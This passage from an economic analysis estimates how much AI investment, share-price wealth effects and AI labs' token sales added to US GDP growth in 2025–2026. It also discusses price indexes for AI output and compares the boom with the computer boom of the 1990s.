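Crowding out is probably real where data centres cluster but small nationally. Building costs in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas rose more than 7% in a year, compared with 3.9% across the country. Oxford Economics expects data centres to make up only 4.5% of American construction in 2030.

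### Share prices and consumer spending

Part of AI's effect appears in the national accounts as consumer spending. When share prices rise, households that own shares feel richer, can borrow more easily and have less reason to save, so they spend more. Economists call this a wealth effect.

In the largest recent estimate, rising wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1% growth in American consumption in 2025. The estimate comes from Bigot and Espic (2026), *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, published by the French central bank. They fitted an equation to quarterly American data from 1990 to 2019, then applied it to 2025. The equation relates growth in consumption to growth in income, government transfers, credit and share prices, and to changes in unemployment. It also includes a correction that pulls consumption back towards its long-run relationship with income and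 wealth.

Half of 2.1% is 1.05 points of consumption growth. Consumption is about 70% of GDP, so the wealth effect added roughly 0.7 points to GDP growth, before subtracting any imports households bought with the money. But the estimate covers all household wealth, and AI is only one reason shares rose. If AI accounted for half of the gain (an assumption, since the equation cannot separate it), the AI part is about 0.35 points, about the same as the net contribution of AI investment in 2025.

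Other estimates are smaller. Goldman Sachs analysts calculated that wealth effects took 0.2 percentage points off annualised consumption growth in the second quarter of 2025 and added 0.3 in the third (reported by investingLive, 2025). The third-quarter figure is equivalent to about 0.2 points of GDP growth, and half of that is 0.1.

A common shortcut for estimating how much rising wealth adds to spending is to multiply the gain by a fixed number of cents per dollar. Advisor Perspectives' *The World Depends on Wealth Effects* (2026) uses Moody's figures of five cents for shares and seven for homes. Over two years, American households' financial assets rose by $19 trillion and the value of their homes by $4 trillion, which implies extra spending of $0.95 trillion plus $0.28 trillion, or about $1.2 trillion. That is 4% of GDP, or two points a year, but the article puts the boost at 0.5% a year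 without explaining the difference. The lower figure is more plausible, because households adjust their spending slowly and not all financial assets are shares. Oxford Economics' *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026) estimates four cents per dollar of shares, which would make the share component a fifth smaller.

If the wealth effect is large, rich households' spending should stand out, because they own most of the stocks. Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026), a forecasting firm, finds that the top fifth's share of consumption has stayed near 40% for 25 years and was unrelated to growth in 2025. This is weaker evidence against a large wealth effect than it looks, because even if the top fifth had done all the extra spending in Bigot and Espic's estimate, its share would have risen only from 40% to about 40.6% in a year.

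Its spending would also have grown about 2.6 points faster than everyone else's, which should show up in credit and debit card data. The Swiss bank Lombard Odier reports only small differences between income groups since 2023, and low-income spending was growing faster in December 2025. The card data fit Goldman's estimate better than the French one.

In 2025, AI investment net of imports contributed about 0.3 points and share prices between 0.1 and 0.35, while lost housing investment may have subtracted up to 0.1. The total is roughly 0.3 to 0.65 points, assuming the Fed would have set the same interest rate without AI. Some of the investment would have happened anyway, which lowers both ends of the range.

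Share prices add to growth only while they are rising. In August 2026, Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* used the French estimate to calculate that if inflation-adjusted household wealth stayed flat in 2026, after rising 5% in 2025, consumption growth would be about one percentage point lower and GDP growth two-thirds of a point lower. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would have been enough to keep wealth flat.

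### Tariffs, taxes and the shutdown

Other events moved the same figures at the same time, including the rush to import before tariffs in early 2025. A company that bought servers in March instead of September raised AI investment in the first half of the year and lowered it in the second, without changing the year's total. The rush also distorted measured GDP, probably because the BEA's surveys missed some of the imported goods that went into warehouses. Average growth over the first two quarters, about 2%, is a better guide to the economy at the time than the figure for either quarter alone.

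In July 2025, Congress allowed firms to deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Under the previous law, they could deduct 40% at once in 2025 and the rest over several years. For a $100 server, at the 21% corporate tax rate and with an 8% return on money, the change is worth about $1.60. Carpinelli and colleagues report that server imports nearly doubled, and the tax change can explain very little of that increase. It could still affect when firms buy. It applies to tractors as well as servers, so it raises investment of every kind, and anyone who attributes all the growth in computer purchases to AI will count some of the tax effect too. TD Economics (2026) also expected higher refunds and lower taxes to support household consumption in 2026, so strong consumer spending that year is not all due to a wealth effect.

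The federal government shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025. The BEA measures much of the government's output by the hours federal employees work, so output fell when staff stayed at home. During the shutdown, the Congressional Budget Office projected that a six-week closure would take about 1.5 points off fourth-quarter growth, and that most of the lost output would be recovered when staff returned. Without the shutdown, the BEA's April estimate of 0.5% growth would have been about 2%, and AI's net share of that growth would have been 7% instead of 28%.

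The shutdown also reduced the quality of the data. It delayed many of the main sources for GDP, according to BEA, which had to combine methods from its first and second estimates to produce one figure for the third quarter of 2025.

Government spending and inventories also affected the 2026 figures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reported an upturn in government spending in the third quarter. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) found that, in the first estimate, inventories made the biggest difference between second-quarter and third-quarter growth.

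### Methods for isolating AI

Economists have four main ways to estimate what the economy would have done without AI.

The simplest method is to extend the pre-2023 trend and count any investment above it as AI. Soto and colleagues cite an example by other Federal Reserve staff, *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025). The result depends heavily on the trend. Suppose investment in a category was $100 billion in 2022 and $200 billion in 2026. With a trend of 4% a year, it would have reached $117 billion, so the method would count $83 billion as AI. With 10% a year, it would have reached $146 billion, leaving $54 billion. The years just before 2023 are a poor guide because the pandemic distorted purchases of computers. The method also counts the effects of tariffs and taxes after 2022 as AI.

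Using records of individual building projects avoids the trend problem, because data centres can be identified from the start. Brandsaas and colleagues need only three inputs: how many planned projects developers abandon, how long the others take to start, and how long they take to finish. If developers announce $100 billion of projects and abandon 30%, the remaining $70 billion becomes investment on a predictable schedule. Their estimates match recent data-centre investment in the national accounts, so the method is good for measuring recent investment and forecasting the next few quarters.

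Beyond that, the forecast depends on plans that nobody has announced yet. Brandsaas and colleagues vary the flow of new plans from a quarter of the 2024–2025 pace to twice that pace, and get between $360 billion and $930 billion of investment in 2027. The difference is almost 2% of GDP. Announced plans are also unreliable. Industrial Info, which tracks projects, recorded a 65% rise in the value of planned data centres in five months, to $1.39 trillion, while the number of projects rose 17%. ConstructConnect's *Data Center Report* (2026) warns that none of the projects it lists as planned is guaranteed to break ground. Even a perfect count of data centres would measure their contribution to growth rather than their net effect, because it would leave out the houses that the same workers might have built.

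Comparing places or industries that AI affects a lot with those it affects little can reveal an effect if the two groups would otherwise have moved together, but often they would not have. Developers build data centres in places that are already growing, and researchers at Brookings found that estimates of local job gains are too high if they ignore this earlier growth. After correcting for it, they found that data centres created some jobs, left wages unchanged and raised home prices by 2% to 5%. The wage result is consistent with KPMG's finding of fast pay growth for electricians, because a few trades can gain a lot without moving the average wage.

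National effects are a bigger problem for these comparisons. If AI raises mortgage rates in every state and share prices for every shareholder, comparing Virginia with Vermont misses both effects. Industry comparisons have a similar weakness. Soto and colleagues sort industries by how much AI could change their work, and put construction and utilities in the low-exposure group. That grouping makes sense for studying productivity, but those two industries build and power the data centres, so they are a poor control group for studying the investment boom.

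Economists can also model the whole economy with and without AI. *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem, 2026), a speech by the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes AI as similar to a "news shock". Firms and investors learn that productivity will be higher in future, so they invest and spend now, before the economy can produce more. Only a whole-economy model covers interest rates, share prices and investment together, which brings it closest to measuring AI's full effect.

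The model's answer depends on how big the news about AI was, which nobody observes. Economists have to infer it from share prices and investment, which also respond to taxes, tariffs and interest rates. The model's assumptions about how strongly households and firms react come from earlier decades. Musalem also mentions work by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which high share prices partly sustain themselves, so the same technology can lead to more than one outcome. If that is right, there is no single no-boom outcome to compare the actual economy with.

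### The computer boom of the 1990s

The last technology investment boom is an example of a full cycle. In the BEA's annual data, business investment grew between 9% and 11% a year from 1997 to 2000, led by computers, software and telecommunications equipment. Business investment was 13% to 14% of GDP, so it contributed about 1.3 to 1.5 points a year to GDP growth, which was more than 4%. It then fell 2.4% in 2001 and 6.9% in 2002, subtracting about 0.3 and 0.9 points from growth. Its contribution to growth therefore fell by more than two points between 2000 and 2002. The Nasdaq share index, which includes most technology companies, lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

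The recession that followed was mild and lasted only from March to November 2001. The Fed cut interest rates quickly, and housing investment rose about 6% in 2002 while business investment fell. This was crowding out in reverse, with other borrowers using more credit once technology companies stopped competing for it. Consumer spending kept growing as share prices fell, although a simple wealth-effect calculation would have predicted a sharp slowdown.

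A slowdown in AI investment would reduce growth even before spending fell. The largest technology companies are expected to increase their spending from about $400 billion in 2025 to about $700 billion in 2026, which would add about 1% of GDP before subtracting imports and spending abroad. If they spent $700 billion again in 2027, they would add nothing to growth. To add another 1% of GDP, they would have to spend about $1 trillion. If spending returned to $400 billion, it would subtract about 1%.

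Falling imports would absorb much of that fall. Goldman Sachs estimates that about two-thirds of data-centre investment pays for imported chips and computing equipment, according to Construction Owners, so the loss to American GDP would be about a third of a point. Taiwan and South Korea would bear most of the rest. A fall in share prices would have no such offset. Econbrowser calculates that American growth would be two-thirds of a point lower if wealth stopped growing, so the stock market could reduce growth more than the drop in investment. Shares made up nearly 40% of American households' gross wealth in 2025, compared with 15% in France, according to Bigot and Espic.

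Output per hour kept growing by about 3% a year or more from 2002 to 2004, even though companies were adding computers more slowly after the investment bust of 2001. Productivity growth slowed only later. The 1990s therefore brought both an investment cycle and a longer-lasting increase in what workers could produce.

### Telling a cycle from a lasting change

A business cycle and a lasting change both produce fast growth, high share prices and strong demand for electricians while AI investment is rising. Their effects differ when investment levels off.

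| What to watch | Ordinary investment cycle | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth after AI investment stops rising | Returns to about 2%, or lower for a time | Stays higher, led by industries that use AI |
| Output per hour in industries that use AI heavily | Keeps its old lead over other industries | Pulls further ahead for several years |
| Consumer spending | Slows when share prices stop rising | Keeps growing with household incomes |
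| Housing and other investment | Recover as interest rates fall | Recover slowly, because firms still want to borrow |

Total GDP growth varies too much to show quickly whether AI has raised the trend. Outside the pandemic, quarterly growth at an annual rate typically varies by about two percentage points around its average. If AI raised the trend by half a percentage point, economists would need about 64 quarters, or 16 years, of data before average growth was two standard errors above the old trend. Comparing industries is faster because a recession or a shutdown affects many of them at once, so its effects partly cancel out.

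Soto and colleagues look for similar signs: productivity gains that go with capital spending, a widening gap between exposed and unexposed industries, and a sustained change in the job market for exposed workers. In July 2026 they judged that the evidence still fitted a buildout. They also warn that capital spending can slow because companies have built enough, expect lower returns, or have trouble raising money. If construction levels off while total capital spending keeps rising, companies may be running into shortages or shifting money from buildings to software.

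## How token sales enter GDP

A data centre starts to earn money when its owner sells computing time or an AI lab sells the output of the models that run there. These sales could keep adding to growth after investment levels off, though how much they add depends on who buys.

### Routes into GDP

A sale counts directly in GDP if the buyer is a final user. Carpinelli and colleagues give an example for each category of final spending.

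| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Consumption | A household buys a ChatGPT subscription |
| Investment | OpenAI trains a model on Amazon's cloud and records the cost as research |
| Government | The Department of Defense runs its models on Microsoft's cloud |
| Exports | A foreign firm uses Google's cloud in an American data centre |

Each dollar of these sales adds a dollar to GDP, minus any imports used to provide the service. For exports, the location of the data centre matters more than the nationality of its owner. If Google serves a German customer from a data centre in Ireland, most of the output is counted as Ireland's.

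Tokens sold to an American business are an intermediate input, so their effect on GDP depends on what the business does next. Suppose a law firm buys $100 of tokens from an American lab that buys no inputs from other firms.

| What else changes at the law firm | Law firm's value added | Lab's value added | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$100 | +$100 | $0 |
| It bills households $250 more | +$150 | +$100 | +$250 |
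| It stops buying $150 of research from abroad | +$50 | +$100 | +$150 |
| It cuts its wage bill by $150 | −$100 | +$100 | $0 |

If nothing else changes, the law firm's profit falls by the amount the lab earns. If the firm cuts wages by $150, the lab earns $100 and the firm's profit rises by $50, so total income stays the same. GDP rises only when the workers who left the firm produce something elsewhere. Lab revenue can therefore grow very fast for a while with little effect on GDP, even if customers are saving money.

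Software that a firm writes for its own use is an exception, because the accounts treat it as investment and value it at what it cost to produce. If a bank's programmers use $100 of tokens to build a payments system, the $100 is part of that investment and belongs in GDP. This could be important because coding tools are a large part of what labs sell to businesses. But statisticians estimate the cost of in-house software largely from programmers' pay, so they may miss the tokens.

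### What the labs and clouds report

The most reliable revenue figures are in Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, the amended prospectus filed on 2 November 2026 ahead of a planned stock market listing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the quarterly results. OpenAI has not published accounts, but it told investors that its third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The earlier OpenAI figures in the table are calculated from growth rates in a Chinese news report, *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026).

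| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.8 billion |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |

Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In dollars, the increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts explain about $0.6 billion of the difference.

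Cloud companies are much larger. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had combined cloud revenue of about $350 billion in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025, and it was growing at well over 20% a year. At 20%, it would have reached about $420 billion a year later. Most of this probably still comes from conventional services such as web hosting and databases, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out, and Microsoft's figure includes subscriptions to office software. The companies do not report AI revenue separately, so we cannot tell from cloud revenue how much AI they sell.

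Headlines often quote an annualised run rate instead of the revenue a company has recorded. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and monthly subscriptions by 12, then adding the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted by Willison (2026). The run rate had reached $81 billion by the autumn (Ehsan, 2026), while third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. Most of the gap is growth, because the run rate covers a later period.

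A run rate is useful for spotting a change early, but it projects four weeks of revenue over a year, even if those weeks were unusual. The figures can also be unreliable. In October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $40 billion. The BEA also annualises quarterly GDP by multiplying by four, so this is the right figure to compare with GDP.

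Labs also differ in how they record sales made through cloud companies. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats Amazon's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some sales through partners. Both methods are legitimate, because the right one depends on which company controls the service and is responsible to the customer. A source told Axios that Anthropic's revenue would be 6% to 10% lower on OpenAI's method (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026), which would make its third-quarter revenue $15.3 billion to $15.9 billion. Anthropic's method better measures what customers spend, while OpenAI's avoids overlap with the clouds' own revenue.

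### Counting the same money twice

The overlap between the revenues of labs and clouds is much bigger than the difference between accounting methods. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic*. That is 58 cents for every dollar of revenue, and much of it went to the same cloud companies that resell its models.

Suppose a start-up sells a coding assistant to a household for $130. The start-up pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, which keeps a $20 commission. Anthropic then spends $58 on computing from the same cloud company. (All these figures except the $58 are invented.) The start-up reports $130 of revenue, Anthropic $100 and the cloud company $78. Together they report $308, but only the household's $130 counts as consumption in GDP.

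Chips count in GDP separately, as part of the servers that cloud companies install. But cloud companies expect to pay for the chips from the rent they charge labs, and labs expect to pay that rent from what they charge customers. Adding the sales of chip makers, cloud companies and labs to measure demand for AI therefore counts the same customer spending up to three times.

### Final users or businesses?

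Nobody has good data on how AI sales divide between final users and businesses. Carpinelli and colleagues assumed in January 2026 that a large share went to final users, because few firms outside the AI industry had adopted the technology. A paper published five months later by the Bank of Canada, Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, takes the opposite view: most AI production counts as an intermediate good. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute.)

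For the labs' sales, the 2026 evidence favours Korinek and McKelvey. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts enterprises' share of Anthropic's revenue at about 80%, and an investor's page by inter.capital puts businesses' share at about 85%. Both figures are consistent with the prospectus. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year accounted for 74% of revenue in the year to September, an average of $2.2 million each. The rest came from another 40 million customers, who spent an average of about $230 each, roughly the price of a year's basic subscription.

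OpenAI relies more on consumers than Anthropic does, but their share of its revenue is falling. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that businesses and consumers each supplied about half of third-quarter revenue. Business revenue had doubled since the previous quarter and consumer revenue had risen 20%. If consumers supply half of OpenAI's revenue and 18% of Anthropic's, they account for about $8 billion of the two labs' combined $27 billion, or 30%.

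American households account for only part of token sales. Data from two banks suggest that 2% to 3% of them pay for AI tools and typically spend $20 to $30 a month, Knightley reports. With about 130 million households, that comes to $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion a year. The total is probably higher, since banks may not recognise subscriptions bought through a phone's app store. OpenAI's consumer business has revenue of about $20 billion a year worldwide. Even if American households paid all of it, it would be only 0.06% of American GDP.

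Sales to foreign businesses count as exports, so they are final sales in the American accounts. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, American exports of computer services ran at an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 11% more than a year earlier. This category includes cloud services and AI subscriptions as well as ordinary IT work. Knightley reports annualised exports of $22 billion and imports of $19 billion for the second quarter of 2026, but these are almost certainly quarterly amounts, since $82 billion a year is $20.5 billion a quarter.

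If so, exports are about $88 billion a year and imports $76 billion. Knightley reports that in real terms exports grew 15% over the year and imports 7.5%. The increase in exports is worth roughly $11 billion, or 0.03% of GDP, and subtracting the increase in imports leaves about half of that. Anthropic's annualized revenue alone rose by $43 billion over the same year, so either its foreign sales are a small part of the total or some of them appear elsewhere in the accounts. The second is plausible because a lab that bills foreign customers through a subsidiary abroad may record its American income as licence fees or profits instead of computer services.

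Carpinelli and colleagues' assumption is more reasonable for computing time, because computing time includes the training of new models, which is investment. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the AI computing done in the United States was worth $219 billion at rental prices in 2025, up from $90 billion in 2024. They have little data on how labs divide this computing, so they assume that half goes to research and training and half to running models for users. On that assumption, training and research accounted for about $64 billion of the increase, or 0.2% of GDP if companies recorded all of it as research. This is more than American households could have added through subscriptions.

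### The data-centre payback calculation

Carpinelli and colleagues also argue that the services from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as building them did. Their calculation starts with one rack of 72 Nvidia chips.

| Item | Cost per rack |
|---|---|
| Server rack | $3.00 million |
| Electrical systems | $0.53 million |
| Cooling | $0.38 million |
| Building | $0.24 million |
| Land | $0.12 million |
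| Other | $0.24 million |
| Total | about $4.5 million |

In October 2025, cloud companies' list prices for renting such a rack ranged from $756 to $1,152 an hour, or $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. Running it costs about $190,000 a year, mainly for electricity. At those prices the rack pays for itself in five to nine months. Carpinelli and colleagues allow for idle time, broken chips, discounts and overheads, and estimate that it takes about a year. If data centres are full and pay back their cost in a year, their annual revenue is about the same as the investment.

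The rental price is the weakest part of this calculation. Large customers sign long contracts at lower prices, which is why Korinek and McKelvey use the cheapest contract rates they can find. Anthropic said the $5 billion of computing it bought under short-term commitments in the third quarter was significantly more expensive than its long-term supply. Assuming the average customer pays half the lowest list price and the rack is in use 70% of the time, the rack would bring in $2.3 million a year. The payback time would be just over two years, and annual revenue would be half the investment instead of one and a half times the investment.

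A bigger problem is that a data centre's rent is not the same as final spending. Large technology companies spent about $400 billion in 2025. Sales to final users on the same scale would now add more than 1% to GDP. Anthropic and OpenAI together sell $108 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, and businesses buy about 70% of it. Some of the remaining data-centre capacity trains models, and some runs Google's and Meta's own products. Those two companies earn most of their money from advertising, which is also an intermediate input for the firms that buy it.

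GDP also makes no deduction for machines wearing out. If a $4.5 million rack lasts five years, $0.9 million of each year's rent only pays for its replacement. Carpinelli and colleagues accept that AI will raise net income much less than GDP, because its hardware needs replacing so often. Much of the replacement equipment will also be imported.

### The most that sales could have added

Knightley's figures imply American GDP of about $33 trillion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion, or 0.2% of GDP, up from $5.5 billion, or 0.02%, a year earlier. Anthropic therefore added at most about 0.19 percentage points directly to current-dollar GDP growth over the year. OpenAI's revenue rose by about $25 billion at an annual rate, or 0.07% of GDP, so the two companies together added at most about 0.26 points.

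The ceiling looks higher when a single quarter's growth is annualised. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and OpenAI's by about $3.3 billion. Quarterly GDP is about $8.25 trillion, so the combined increase was 0.1% of GDP, or 0.4 points at an annual rate. Current-dollar GDP grew 6.2% in that quarter, so the two labs could have accounted for at most about 7% of that growth.

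The actual contribution is below these ceilings because some sales do not go to final users, some inputs are imported, and some customers cut other spending to pay for tokens. Counting only the 30% of sales that go to individuals lowers the year's contribution to about 0.08 points. Including exports to foreign businesses, government purchases and tokens used to write software would raise it. A household that cancels a streaming service to pay for ChatGPT adds almost nothing to GDP. A reasonable estimate for direct sales by the two labs over the year is 0.1 to 0.2 points, less than half of what AI investment contributed after subtracting imports. Other sellers, especially Google, would add to this, but much of their revenue overlaps with the labs'.

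These figures are in current dollars, and real growth could be higher if the accounts capture the fall in token prices. They also leave out any extra output that business customers produce with the tokens. That output could eventually be far larger than the sales.

### What the sales are evidence of

A firm that pays $1 million for tokens expects them to be worth at least $1 million to it. Many buyers will get more value than that, since a customer who would have paid $3 million still pays $1 million. Sales are therefore evidence that customers expect AI to be useful, and the fast growth in sales shows that these expectations are spreading or rising.

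Companies' expectations of AI can be wrong. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Managers may also buy AI because competitors are buying it, or to satisfy their boards.

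Repeat purchases are better evidence than first purchases, because the customer has seen the results. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. That is hard to explain if most of them were disappointed. Bain's finding can still be right, because its survey counts small and heavy users equally, while Anthropic earns most of its money from a few thousand heavy users. AI may be worth a lot to software companies and little so far to the typical firm. Even repeat purchases are evidence only of what the tokens are worth to the buyer. A company that spends $1 million on AI to win customers from a rival gets its money's worth without the economy producing any more.

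Customers also buy more when investors' money keeps prices low, so some of the demand would disappear if labs had to break even. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned.

Anthropic's accounts make it look less likely that labs generally sell tokens below cost. Its revenue was 1.7 times its spending on computing, including computing for research. It had an operating loss of $567 million, but that included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Its operating cash flow was $6.6 billion over nine months, although it saves cash by paying staff partly in shares. Korinek and McKelvey cite research that finds modest but positive margins on running models across the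 industry. Labs probably lose money mainly because they spend heavily on the next model, not because of the price of today's tokens. Some heavy subscribers may still cost more to serve than they pay.

A lab that loses money can still add to GDP. Suppose a lab sells $100 of subscriptions to households, spends $80 on serving them and spends another $90 on developing a new model. It loses $70. The accounts record $100 of consumption and $90 of research investment, so the lab adds $190 to GDP if all the inputs are American. The $90 counts even if the new model turns out to be useless, because statisticians value research at its cost. Losses are therefore a better guide to whether the activity can continue than to its current size.

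About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week but nearly 100 million pay, so more than nine in ten users add nothing to consumption in GDP. Revenue understates AI's value to them, since many would presumably pay something if they had to. But GDP leaves out other free services too, and including them would mean guessing a price. Free use at work can still raise GDP if it helps an employee produce more. Advertising, which OpenAI said in August was bringing in $1 billion a year, counts as a cost to the advertisers.

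### Circular financing

Some of the industry's money moves in a circle between AI labs and their investors. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, supply most of its computing and resell its models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). In one agreement, Amazon committed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. If Amazon buys $10 of a lab's shares and the lab spends the $10 on Amazon's computers, Amazon's cloud revenue rises by $10 without any spending by outside customers.

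When an investor buys shares in an AI lab and the lab spends the money on computing, GDP excludes the share purchase but includes the computing if the lab uses it to train a model. Counting the computing is correct because it uses real electricity and chips. But the spending depends on investors' confidence and could stop quickly if share prices fell.

Circular financing distorts the clouds' revenue more than the labs'. Anthropic's customers pay for its tokens, although some of them also depend on AI investors. Its five largest customers supplied 21% of third-quarter revenue. Even if investors funded all of that, the remaining $13.4 billion was almost ten times Anthropic's total revenue a year earlier. Some of the smaller customers are start-ups funded by venture capital, so revenue independent of investors was below $13.4 billion, but it would have to be about a tenth of that for growth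 over the year to disappear.

Long contracts make cloud providers' revenue a poor early warning of weaker demand. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Its customers have signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future purchases, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. Anthropic has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could keep paying for about two years even if sales collapsed. Cloud providers would still report revenue from Anthropic during that time, and only Anthropic's own sales would show that customers had left.

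## Falling token prices and the measurement of AI output

Real GDP measures quantities, so the growth that AI sales add to it depends on the price index statisticians use to deflate those sales. Suppose a lab sells $100 million of tokens in one year and $240 million in the next. The lab has sold 2.4 times as much AI if the price of a given amount has not changed, 4.8 times as much if the price has halved, and about 38 times as much if it has fallen to a sixteenth.

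The BEA has no price index for AI. Three economists at the agency, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), explain in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that it relies on producer and consumer price indexes and some private data, none of which single out AI products. These indexes mostly follow conventional software and services, whose prices change slowly, so the official figures for real AI output probably do not grow much faster than sales.

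Korinek and McKelvey built an index specifically for AI and found a price drop close to the most extreme case above. By their figures, the output of AI models grew about 39-fold in 2024 and again in 2025.

### From electricity to spending

No official source records how much computing AI uses, so Korinek and McKelvey start with projections of the electricity that American AI data centres consume. They use technical data on each type of chip to convert electricity into hours of use, and rental prices to convert the hours into dollars. For example, if a chip and its share of the servers and cooling draw one kilowatt, a million kilowatt-hours is a million chip-hours, worth $2 million at a rental price of $2 an hour.

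| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of AI computing | $36.9 billion | $90.5 billion | $219.2 billion |
| Growth | | 145% | 142% |
| Computing done, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Growth | | 212% | 214% |

Computing grew faster than spending because newer chips do nearly 30% more work per dollar each year.

Korinek and McKelvey checked these figures against worldwide chip sales, which imply that spending grew 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025. They consider the two methods consistent because one covers the United States and the other the world. The 2025 growth rates are close, but the 2024 rates differ widely, and the difference in coverage explains this only if AI computing grew much faster abroad than in the United States that year.

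### Prices at a fixed level of capability

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected the price data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They group models by their combined score on eight tests of skills such as mathematics, science and coding, and track the lowest price in each group. Korinek and McKelvey link the monthly changes in these lowest prices into a chain, as the BEA does for GDP.

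The resulting index falls about 97% a year, to roughly one thirty-fifth of its starting level. But models' answers to the same test questions also get about 2.2 times longer each year, so customers need more tokens for the same job. The price of an answer therefore falls less than the price of a token:

35 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 16

A 16-fold fall is a drop of 94%. Spending on running models for users, which the industry calls inference, grew about 2.4 times, so

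2.4 × 16 ≈ 39

Better chips account for a factor of about 1.3 in the 39-fold growth in output, and more spending for a factor of 2.4. The remaining factor of 12 comes mostly from better software, if prices follow costs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) also attributes the fall in token prices to software and model design, not hardware.

For training, Korinek and McKelvey use research showing that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year, an efficiency gain of just under a factor of three. Computing for training grew by a factor of 3.1, so output grew by a factor of about nine. The average of 39 and 9 is 24, which gives their headline growth rate of nearly 2,300% a year for AI production as a whole.

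### "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey then treat the AI industry as a separate country, which contains the data centres and labs and buys electricity and labour from everybody else. Its GDP is what it produces minus what it buys from outside.

| 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Training and research | 110 |
| AI services | 164 |
| Electricity | −12 |
| Staff | −11 |
| AI GDP | 251 |

That is about 0.8% of American GDP, similar to the revenue of the country's passenger airlines. It grew 145% in current dollars in 2025 and about 2,660% in real terms.

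The $164 billion for services is an estimate of what the computing would sell for with a 50% markup, and actual sales were much lower. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had sales at an annual rate of about $21 billion. Other companies' sales account for some of the gap, but much of the computing runs free chatbots and other products that users do not pay for directly. Including free use helps measure how much AI people use, but it makes the figure a poor guide to what AI adds to GDP as countries now measure it.

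In 2023 prices, AI GDP rises from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, about the size of the American economy. People use that much AI because it became cheap, and nobody would have bought as much at 2023 prices, so the real figures should not be read as dollar amounts either.

### How reliable is the price index?

The index follows the cheapest model in each group, but most customers buy a more expensive one. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which anyone can run, cost about 90% less than proprietary models with the same score, yet accounted for only 25% of OpenRouter's token use in December 2025. Suppose a proprietary model costs $10 and an open model with the same score arrives at $1. The index falls 90%, but if a quarter of customers switch, the average price customers pay falls only 22.5%.

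The remaining customers may be paying for reliability, privacy or abilities that the tests don't measure, or they may not have got round to switching. If they are paying for quality, test scores miss differences worth a tenfold gap in price, which is a serious problem for an index that uses them to hold quality constant. Demirer and colleagues themselves warn that a rise in the score from 20 to 21 may not be worth the same as a rise from 60 to 61.

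Estimates differ even for the same class of model. Demirer and colleagues find that the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the fall at just over 40-fold between early 2023 and early 2025. The estimates probably differ partly because Demirer and colleagues use the price of the text a customer sends to a model, while the 40-fold figure is for the text the model writes, which usually costs more.

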